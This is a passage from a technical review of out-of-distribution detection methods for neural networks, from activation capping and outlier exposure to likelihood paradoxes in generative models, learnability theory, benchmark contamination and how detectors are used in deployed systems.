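*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has tokens with features (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The token features of both texts average to (0, 0), although the texts share no tokens.

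AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns several lists of numbers called queries. For each query *w*, it multiplies each token's features by the corresponding numbers in *w*, adds up the products and applies softmax across the tokens to get their weights. It then measures the difference along *w* between the text's weighted average and the corresponding average over the whole training corpus, and adds the squared differences over all queries. In the example, if *w* = (1, 1) and the softmax is sharp enough to put nearly all the weight on the best-matching token, the familiar text and the corpus both give a value of 2, from the token (1, 1), so the difference is 0. Both tokens of the unfamiliar text give 0, so the squared difference is 4. If all tokens have equal weight and there are as many queries as features, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

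Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the input's features accepted only 2% of Reddit posts, but 92% of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. AP-OOD accepted 13% of those articles. The model's own perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its summary a lower probability, gave an AUROC of 0.42 on them, worse than guessing. Detection was much harder for English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD accepted an average of 70% of unfamiliar texts (FPR95), compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

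### Changing activations before scoring

Some methods keep the energy score but change the features used to compute it. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that unfamiliar images often made a few of the features before the last layer of an ImageNet classifier extremely large. Their method caps each feature *h* at a limit *c*, replacing it with min(*h*, *c*), and computes the logits and the energy score from the capped features. They set *c* so that 90% of feature values on familiar data fall below it.

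Suppose the dog logit is the sum of ten features. A real dog activates all ten at 0.9, and an aeroplane activates one at 7 and four at 0.5, so both produce a logit of 9. Capping each activation at 1 leaves the dog's logit at 9 but lowers the aeroplane's to 3. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that new objects activate fewer features, since a few very strong activations can make up for the missing ones if there is no cap.

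ReAct reduced FPR95 from 56% to 20% on photographs of plants and animals outside the ImageNet classes, but only from 54% to 47% on textures. ReAct cannot detect an input that activates the usual features at their usual strength. Capping activations at the 90th percentile lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A developer can avoid this loss by classifying accepted inputs with the original features. Capping at the 65th percentile raised FPR95 to 75%, which is worse than with no cap.

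A more recent method, *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), uses information from slightly earlier in the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a small grid of values for each feature, recording where in the picture the feature occurs, and the network averages each grid into one number. A feature that is weakly active everywhere can therefore have the same average as one that is strongly active in a single spot. *Catalyst* takes another statistic from each grid, such as its maximum or standard deviation, caps it as ReAct does, adds up the results over all features and multiplies the detection score by the total.

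Using the maximum as the statistic, Catalyst lowered the energy score's FPR95 on one CIFAR-10 network from 35.5% to 16.6%, and to 13.2% when combined with ReAct. However, Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over an earlier method of the same type when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's. They suggest that the two datasets' features are too similar in this layer.

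### Training with stand-in outliers

*Outlier exposure* trains the classifier on a large and varied collection of images that belong to none of its classes, to represent the other unfamiliar inputs it might receive. The training loss combines the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct class of a familiar image with a penalty for assigning unequal probabilities to the classes on an outlier. The penalty on outliers is the average over all classes of minus the logarithm of the class's probability.

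For an outlier with probabilities of 0.05 for cat and 0.95 for dog, this penalty is 1.52. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. Training therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on the outliers, and the developer hopes the effect extends to other unfamiliar images.

Equal probabilities can occur at any level of the logits, so Liu and colleagues designed a version for the energy score. They set a lower limit for familiar images and an upper limit for outliers, and add a penalty equal to the square of any violation. If the limits were 20 and 5, a house number with an energy score of 7.11 would incur a penalty of 2.11² ≈ 4.5. Scores beyond the limits incur no penalty, so training does not push them further. For their CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 was 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after training with the energy limits. The outliers came from 80 Million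 Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, from which Liu and colleagues had removed everything that appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

These error rates are very low, but a detector trained this way can miss inputs that don't resemble its training outliers. Outliers collected from across the web cover scenery and house numbers fairly well. Hein and colleagues trained their networks on noise instead, and the networks' confidence fell on noise but stayed high on unfamiliar photographs.

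Varied outliers are also hard to find in some fields. Hofmann and colleagues mention translation from less widely spoken languages, and recordings of faulty machines, which are scarce because faults are rare. AP-OOD works without outliers, but it can learn to give large distances to any that are available.

### Disagreement between networks

Networks with different random starting weights can learn equally good rules for telling cats from dogs but give different answers when shown an aeroplane. In an *ensemble*, a developer trains several such networks on the same data, averages their probabilities and checks how far they disagree. A *Bayesian* neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, and the developer draws many complete sets of weights from these distributions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by running one network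 repeatedly, with a different random part switched off each time.

Two common measures use *entropy*, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. *Mutual information* is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, which leaves only the part due to disagreement between them.

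Suppose two networks are given an image of a dog almost entirely under a blanket, and both return 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for cat. The average is 0.5 for each class, and predictive entropy is 0.69. Each network's own entropy is also 0.69, so mutual information is 0 and the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the aeroplane, suppose one network returns 0.95 for dog and the other 0.95 for cat. The average and predictive entropy are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is only 0.20, so mutual information is 0.49 and the uncertainty is epistemic.

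Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested how well networks detect unfamiliar inputs when training data are scarce. They trained digit classifiers on 5,000 images and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary network's entropy gave an AUROC of 0.79, while a Bayesian neural network reached 0.94 with either measure. With only 500 training images, the ordinary network's score fell to 0.52, close to chance, while the Bayesian measures still reached at least 0.82.

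On CIFAR-10, by contrast, predictive entropy reached 0.97 for textures, while mutual information reached only 0.56. Mutual information may have scored lower because all the sampled networks lay close to the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, which made their predictions too similar. The best score in that experiment came from averaging the logits over 500 sampled networks and taking the maximum.

Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all make, and some of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images also fooled a second network. If a fox shares features with dogs, every network trained on cats and dogs may learn those features and classify the fox as a dog. Ensembles also multiply the computation required, because each network must process every input.

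### Estimating how probable an input is

A more direct approach is to model the training data and reject inputs that are improbable under the model. Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, can do this because they also assign each input a *probability density*, which researchers often call the likelihood. This is the probability per unit of volume around the input.

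An autoregressive model goes through an image pixel by pixel, predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. A *flow* uses a reversible function that turns an image *x* into a list *z* of equally many numbers, which should follow a bell curve. The log density of the image is the log density of *z* plus a term for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around *x*:

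log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det *J*|

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *z* with respect to *x*.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow-based generative model on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. The model assigned higher density to the house numbers than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.46, on a scale where lower values mean higher density. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the typical house number had a density around 2^3300 times higher. The result also held for an autoregressive model and a third type of generative model, and when the training images were of clothing and the test images were of digits. Averaging five flow-based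 models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

The effect did not occur in reverse: a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood can therefore be used to detect images that are more complex than the training data, but it tends to miss simpler ones.

#### Why simple images get high density

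Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by proposing that the house-number images "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have nearly the same average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less, so they lie nearer the centre, where density is highest. If so, moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's density, and it did. But their mathematical argument uses a local approximation and covers only flows whose stretching term is the same for every image.

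A correct model can assign high density to points near the centre. A bell curve with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, *e*^1536 times higher than at a typical sample. Yet practically every sample lies about 55 units from the centre, because there is so little volume near it. Data are *typical* when they have about the same density as real samples, so a point's density can be too high for it to be typical. *Machine Learning* (2025) adds that directions in which the training data vary very little can dominate the likelihood, so a small difference in those directions may outweigh everything else in the image.

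*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model can assign high probability density to images it never generates. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability in a region with a volume of 1 and the remaining 0.1% in a region with a volume of 0.0001. The density is about 1 in the large region and 10 in the small one, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from the small one. Simple images occupy such small regions because they can vary in fewer ways. A plain grey image can change only in its overall shade and still be plain, while a photograph of a horse can change in many ways and still show a horse.

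This explains how an image can be rare despite having high density, but not why training raises the density of simple images the model has never processed. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier work which found that flows mainly capture local patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels. Unfamiliar images often have the same patterns and correlations.

Newer evidence suggests that the tendency to assign higher density to simpler images is very general. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model. The rankings mostly agreed with one another and with a ranking by compressed file size, smallest first. The rank correlation with compressed size was 0.90 for one autoregressive model and 0.76 for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The ranking from one image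 encoder, DINOv2, was almost unrelated to most of the others.

Lu and colleagues then trained models on a single image, the one the original models had rated least probable. An autoregressive model trained this way still ranked the test images almost as before, with a correlation of about 0.95. For a flow model, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. So the preference cannot come just from having many simple training pictures, or from the relation between two particular datasets. Lu and colleagues do not offer a definitive explanation for it.

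#### Replacing or correcting the likelihood

A typicality test rejects inputs whose density is either too high or too low. For a single input, it measures how far −log *p*(*x*) is from its average under the model's own distribution. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied this test to a diffusion model and reported large gains on house numbers and constant images. The test still misses unfamiliar images whose density is ordinary.

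Kamkari and colleagues instead accept an input only if its density is high and the region around it has many dimensions. To estimate the number of dimensions with a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would correct each noisy copy. These corrections point back towards the set of plausible images, at right angles to it. Subtracting the number of independent correction directions from the total number of pixel values therefore gives the number of dimensions, which is the number of independent ways the image can vary and remain plausible. The method rejects images of house numbers because the region around them has too few dimensions, even though their density is high.

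Another correction combines the density with the image's compressed file size. Lu and colleagues found that a flow with such a correction still ranked CIFAR-10 images from simple to complex, and that the ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with compressed size. The correction can move the boundary between two datasets without removing the bias toward simple images.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a stored set of familiar examples and applies more distortion to inputs that resemble them less. Distortion lowers the density that the flow model assigns to an input, so unfamiliar inputs receive lower densities than familiar ones. The method worked even when the flow model received noise instead of the image, which implies that the comparison with stored examples can detect unfamiliar inputs even if the flow model has no information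 about the image.

A more accurate generative model does not always detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which detection improved steadily as a simple model of the data became less accurate. The choice of what to model seems to matter more. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) estimated the density of a pretrained encoder's features instead of pixels. With a diffusion model as the estimator, likelihood performed about as well as the leading methods. Modeling features removes much of the influence of pixel-level simplicity, but any object that the encoder confuses with a familiar one will still receive a high likelihood.

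Diffusion models can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs without estimating a probability density. A detector can add noise to an input, use the model to remove the noise and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on butterflies should restore a butterfly better than a lorry. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this method at several noise levels with several similarity measures, and keeps all the results as a list. With the paper's butterfly model, a measure of structure detected flipped and partly blacked-out pictures. A measure closer to human judgements of similarity responded strongly to CIFAR photographs but little to the black patches.

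One detection method keeps a list of scores for each input because a single score cannot identify what is unusual about it. The paper describing the method proves that whenever different inputs share a score, there are different distributions of inputs with exactly the same spread of scores. A single-score detector might therefore be unable to distinguish a batch of cat sketches from a batch of aeroplanes, although the classifier should answer for the sketches and decline for the aeroplanes. The method matched or exceeded leading detectors and could also classify the kind of change in the inputs.

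### Comparing images with words

Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learn from pictures and their captions. One encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To classify a picture without training the model on the classes, a developer encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Closeness is measured by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

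The simplest detection score is the largest value after applying softmax to these similarities. This score can still be high when none of the phrases fits the image. Suppose an image of an aeroplane has similarities of 0.18 with "cat" and 0.19 with "dog", and the model multiplies similarities by 100 before softmax. The logits are then 18 and 19, and the confidence in "dog" is 0.73.

Adding words for other things to the list helps. If the list also contains "aeroplane", with a similarity of 0.28, the logit for "aeroplane" is 28, and "cat" and "dog" together get less than 0.02% of the probability. A detector can use thousands of such words, chosen to be unlike the class names, and score an input by the share of probability left for the real classes. This is a practical form of the "none of these" class because the developer needs only words, not pictures.

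The method detects common objects that have a name on the list and appeared often in CLIP's training captions. In a cat-or-dog task, it flags an aeroplane because CLIP recognises it as something other than a cat or dog, not because it detects that the object is new. It can miss an object that no word on the list describes well, such as a rare fault in a machine part, if the nearest phrase is one of the classes. CLIP also responds to writing in pictures, so a page with "dog" printed on it in large letters may match "a photo of a dog".

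## Whether a classifier trained on known classes can recognise unknown ones

Most of the scores described so far come from a classifier trained only to tell its known classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that such a classifier is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it learns only what separates those classes. Scores based on features measure whether an input's features are unusual, and scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution, so they argue that some errors will remain however a developer computes the score.

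The experiments support each step. But the error that remains varies enormously, from almost nothing on some test sets to near-total failure on others.

### What a classifier has reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs and got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, a network can rely on features such as fur or legs, which dogs have too. When Li and colleagues plotted the network's features along their two main directions of variation, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats.

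A classifier can mistake an unfamiliar class for a known one even when the two look nothing alike. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them had about the same spread as its scores for real trucks.

Networks with two or three classes make the problem look worse than it usually is, because they need far fewer features than a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues therefore took four ImageNet classifiers and used their features to train a separate linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The oracle learned from examples of both, whereas the developer of a real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. The oracle still made errors on new pictures from the harder test sets, such as ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside the 1,000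 classes. Li and colleagues treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score of 1 as error that no feature-based method can remove.

That is an estimate, not a strict limit. A linear classifier's boundary in the feature space is flat, while one based on Mahalanobis distance is curved, so a detector could in principle separate some pictures that the oracle cannot. But no detector can recover a difference that the encoder has completely discarded, and the three-class network seems close to that case.

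### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Even when the features contain the relevant difference, a distance score may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues found the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. This raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. For the two transformers they tested, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

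However, they had chosen the directions using the unfamiliar test pictures. When they chose 32 directions to detect ImageNet-OOD with one of the transformers, detection got worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't know which directions to keep. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, improved detection with the transformers little or not at all.

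Li and colleagues argue against density models with an example in which inputs have a single feature. Among familiar inputs, the feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and among unfamiliar inputs it follows the same curve with mean 2. A perfectly accurate model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. This ranking gives −2 and 2 the same score, although an input at −2 is about 400 times more probable under the familiar curve than under the unfamiliar one. Ranking higher values as more likely to be unfamiliar gives 0.92, the best possible result. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the same ranking would give 0.08. Choosing between these rankings requires information about the unfamiliar inputs, which a model of the familiar data lacks.

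Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proved a general version of this. If familiar and unfamiliar features follow bell curves of the same shape, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector depends on the distance between their centres, relative to the spread of the familiar data, and not on the direction from one centre to the other.

Scores based on logits have a different weakness, because a classifier's uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the listed classes, so more than one label is right. These photographs are familiar by any definition, since they come from the same collection as the training data. Li and colleagues identified them from human annotations and found that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar pictures. The AUROC for telling them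 apart from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

Classifiers can also mistake unfamiliar pictures for familiar ones. ImageNet classifiers were so confident about pictures of striped textures that detectors using logit scores identified them as unfamiliar no better than chance. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a detector using confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures when set to accept 95% of familiar ones (FPR95).

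Li and colleagues found similar failures in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors based on logit scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia text. The caption result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the caption pairs call for the same three answers as the training data, and a useful detector should accept them if the model still answers them correctly.

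### Proposed remedies

If classifiers fail because they learn too few features, larger models with broader training should help. They do, but the improvement is slow. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was a version of the image encoder DINOv2, pretrained on internet-scale data. Using its features, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. At every model size, the best of six detection scores did worse than the oracle, largely because irrelevant features affected the scores.

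Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. Li and colleagues object that more data from the known classes reduces this uncertainty without making unfamiliar inputs any rarer. They trained a Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew, until it did about as well as an ordinary last layer. This fits Raina and Schmah's finding that Bayesian networks had their largest advantage when training images were scarce.

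The objection is most convincing for simple models like that last layer. More flexible networks could still disagree with each other in useful ways, however much data from the known classes they are trained on.

Outlier exposure can make a network less accurate on altered images of familiar classes, an effect that detection benchmarks don't measure. In Li and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most sets of new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But it also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images, which included noisy and blurred photographs. A network trained to give low confidence to everything outside a narrow range also gives low confidence to unusual examples of familiar classes, such as odd-looking dogs.

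Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs worked only when those inputs resembled the class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Combining a feature score with a logit score helped on textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere.

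Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want a system to cope with altered inputs or to reject new kinds of input, since methods for rejecting new kinds can make a system worse at handling altered ones. Of the remedies, they are most positive about pretraining on many classes. They consider adding an extra class the most natural correction, but only where a developer can collect representative examples.

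### How well detectors do in comparative tests

A detector can be useful even if its score measures the wrong thing, as long as it usually gives the right answer. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Balachandran compared detectors that used only familiar data with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data, in 19 tests covering images, text and scanned documents. The linear classifier's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00. When the task was to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, the best detector came within 0.001 of it. On most near-OOD tests the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10. The largest gap was 0.29, for a classifier of newsgroup posts that had to detect posts about Mac hardware. These results suggest that detectors do much worse without unfamiliar examples in some hard cases, but not in most.

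The best score depends on the classifier and on how unfamiliar the inputs are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on four image datasets. For VGG-13, an older convolutional design, the energy score and the maximum logit performed best on near-OOD inputs. As the inputs became less similar to the training data, scores based on similarity to class averages or distance to decision boundaries performed best instead. For a fine-tuned vision transformer, no family of scores was clearly best on near-OOD inputs. On inputs at middle distance, the best score for three of the four datasets measured how much of the feature list is lost when it is compressed to the main patterns in the training data.

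Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to *neural collapse*, a tendency for the features of each class to shrink towards the class average late in training while the averages spread out evenly. The convolutional networks had collapsed much further than the transformers. The researchers trained a simple model on results from VGG-13 networks to predict which scores would do well from eight measures of collapse. They then applied it to ResNet-18, a different convolutional design, where it shortlisted about eight scores for each network without using any unfamiliar data for that network.

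The table shows how much worse the best score on the shortlist was than the best score overall. The score measures how many wrong answers get past the detector, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

| Distance from training data | Best single fixed score | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

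The predicted shortlist cut the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. Much of this reduction comes from having eight choices instead of one, as the random shortlists show, and a developer would still have to choose among the eight. The method's advantage also did not carry over to 47 ImageNet models or to fine-tuned transformers, where random shortlists did about as well.

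Training affects detection even within one architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 differently trained versions of the ResNet-50 network. As classification accuracy rose, average detection improved up to a point and then declined. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the decline came with training recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, for example by blending pictures together.

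Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) report a more extreme case in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and used ODIN to detect images of random noise. ODIN's AUROC was 0.998 on one network and 0.055 on another, where noise scored as more familiar than a real photograph about 94% of the time. They had tuned ODIN once for all four networks, as a developer relying on published settings might.

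### When detection can be learned

Li and colleagues' main argument concerns detectors built on classifiers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. In their framework, a *domain* is a distribution of familiar inputs paired with a distribution of unfamiliar ones. The algorithm receives *n* labelled familiar examples and returns a rule that gives each input a class or rejects it. The rule's *risk* is its average loss,

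*R* = (1 − *α*) *R*_in + *α* *R*_out

where *R*_in and *R*_out are its average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and *α* is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Detection is *learnable* for a set of domains if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest that any available rule can achieve as *n* grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. This is a demanding standard. The algorithm receives no unfamiliar examples, so it has to succeed against every kind of unfamiliar input that the set allows.

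The first obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 20% of each are animals too blurred to identify, and the same pictures can appear in both groups. A rule that accepts blurred animals gets 20% of unfamiliar inputs wrong, and a rule that rejects them gets 20% of familiar inputs wrong. If *α* is 0.1, accepting them gives a risk of 0.02 and rejecting them gives 0.18. If *α* is 0.9, these figures are reversed. The training examples contain no information about *α*, so no algorithm can choose the better rule in both cases. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable when such overlap is possible and *α* can take any value, provided that the available rules can reduce the loss to zero when all inputs are familiar or all are unfamiliar.

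Detection can fail even when known and unknown classes don't overlap, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where an unfamiliar class might lie. Fang and colleagues proved that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but a small CIFAR-10 picture can take 256^3072 forms. A guarantee that might require a comparable number of training examples is of no practical use.

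Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, got less pessimistic results by relaxing the standard. Fang and colleagues required a single rate of improvement for all domains, which means fixing in advance how many examples will suffice. Garov and Chaudhuri also considered algorithms that always finish but may need more examples for some domains than others. The table gives their results for several assumptions about the data.

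| Assumption | Learnable without a fixed sample size | Learnable with a fixed sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of limited width |
| They don't overlap, and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They don't overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
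| As in the row above, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

When a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm can accept an input only if it is closer than that to a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as examples accumulate, the accepted area grows to cover nearly all familiar ones. This is nearest-neighbour detection with a single neighbour. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also found that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds in the limit for far-OOD inputs, under similar conditions. They left open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

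These guarantees apply when the supply of examples is unlimited. The number of examples required can grow exponentially with the number of features, and a common CIFAR-10 network has 512 features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theory predicts because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier.

The theory also clarifies the three-class experiment. The detector works on features, so an encoder that gives dogs and cats the same features makes the two classes overlap, even though no photograph belongs to both. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, which agrees with the comparative tests.

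### Where "unfamiliar" begins

A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible when one group is photographs and the other is handwritten digits. It is less plausible for dogs and wolves, which can interbreed, or for pictures from a camera whose lens gets slightly dirtier every day. Any new picture differs from the training pictures in some way, so someone has to decide which differences make a picture unfamiliar.

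Li and colleagues conclude that the definition of "out of distribution" is ultimately up to the user. They imagine training data split evenly between pictures of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If every breed within a species is equally common, each cat breed is 100 times more common than each dog breed. An accurate density model that tracks breeds would then rate any dog as far less familiar than any cat. That makes no sense if the user wants to detect other animals, for which a model of the two species would be enough, but detecting new breeds requires the model that tracks breeds.

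Typicality tests still depend on a choice of what to measure. For data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions, a point at the exact centre is highly unusual when judged by its distance from the centre, but ordinary when judged by the average of its coordinates.

People who design benchmarks decide for the user which inputs count as unfamiliar. Jaziri and colleagues counted flipped and adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar, along with butterflies and handwritten digits. Standard detectors had a high AUROC on all of these. They scored the altered photographs as more familiar than the butterflies and digits, which a user would want if the classifier can still name a flipped cat. But the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar input overlapped heavily, so no threshold would cleanly accept the flipped cats and reject the butterflies.

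Where a benchmark draws the line between near and far can also change which detector appears best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that three versions of the CLIP image-text model mostly agreed on the order of datasets from near to far, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 on three of their four distance measures. The boundaries were less stable, and their procedure divided the unfamiliar datasets into three groups for the smaller collections but two for ImageNet. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detection scores tied for best on far inputs under the usual division into near and far. When a middle group was separated out, one score did best on that group and two others did best on the far inputs.

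Researchers can also go wrong by using how hard an unfamiliar input is to detect as the measure of how near it is to the known classes. Balachandran had earlier reported that the gap between detectors and a classifier with labelled examples widens as unfamiliar inputs get nearer, with a correlation of −0.79. The distance measure was a detection score, so the correlation was partly a result of how distance was measured. With an independent measure, the correlation shrank to −0.035, and Balachandran withdrew the claim.

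### Test sets that contain known classes

Even with an agreed definition of an unknown class, a test can contain inputs that don't meet it. Balachandran tested a detector on a benchmark of scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The detector switched off random parts of a transformer, recorded how the features changed, and applied the Mahalanobis distance to the results. The benchmark labelled memos as the unknown class, but the classifier had trained on memos, and Balachandran had fitted the detector to data that included them. The test therefore counted it as an error when the detector correctly scored memos as familiar.

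Balachandran then removed the memos from the training data, retrained the classifier and fitted the detector again. The detector's AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for an ordinary Mahalanobis detector and from 0.634 to 0.924 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which had never been in the training data, raised the original detector's AUROC to 0.936 without retraining.

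When a benchmark is contaminated in this way, a linear classifier given labels can separate the trained class from the others almost perfectly, because the network learned to do that, while detectors fitted to familiar data score the class as ordinary. Balachandran's test therefore flags a benchmark if the linear classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of two standard detectors stays below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated benchmarks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. In that one, a CIFAR-100 network had to detect CIFAR-10 pictures, whose broad categories largely coincide with groups of CIFAR-100 classes.

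Balachandran also applied the test to 24 standard pairings of image datasets. It flagged only that same pairing, again because the two datasets are similar. The usual practice of taking unfamiliar images from a second dataset seems to avoid this form of contamination, so contamination can't explain the weaknesses that Li and colleagues found. The gaps Balachandran measured in the 19 tests remained after the correction.

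Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), who found that in some widely used test sets for ImageNet classifiers, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images contained objects from the known classes. A detector that accepts such an image because it shows a dog from a known class is scored as wrong, even though the decision is reasonable.

Pretraining can make a detector look better than it is. Li and colleagues tested 54 models, and some whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than other strong models with almost the same classification accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so the test objects were already in these models' pretraining data, even though they were not in the final list of classes. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle objects that were also missing from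 their pretraining.

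## Detectors in deployed systems

For a detection score to prevent harm, a developer must choose a threshold, decide what the system does when a score falls below it, and check that this response is safe. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) advise developers to set measurable targets for error rates at the design stage. Without such targets, engineers cannot test whether a system meets a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

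When an alarm goes off, the system can stop, hand over to a person or switch to a simpler system. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. A person can take over only if they are paying attention and have enough time. A simpler system helps only if the same input doesn't make it fail too.

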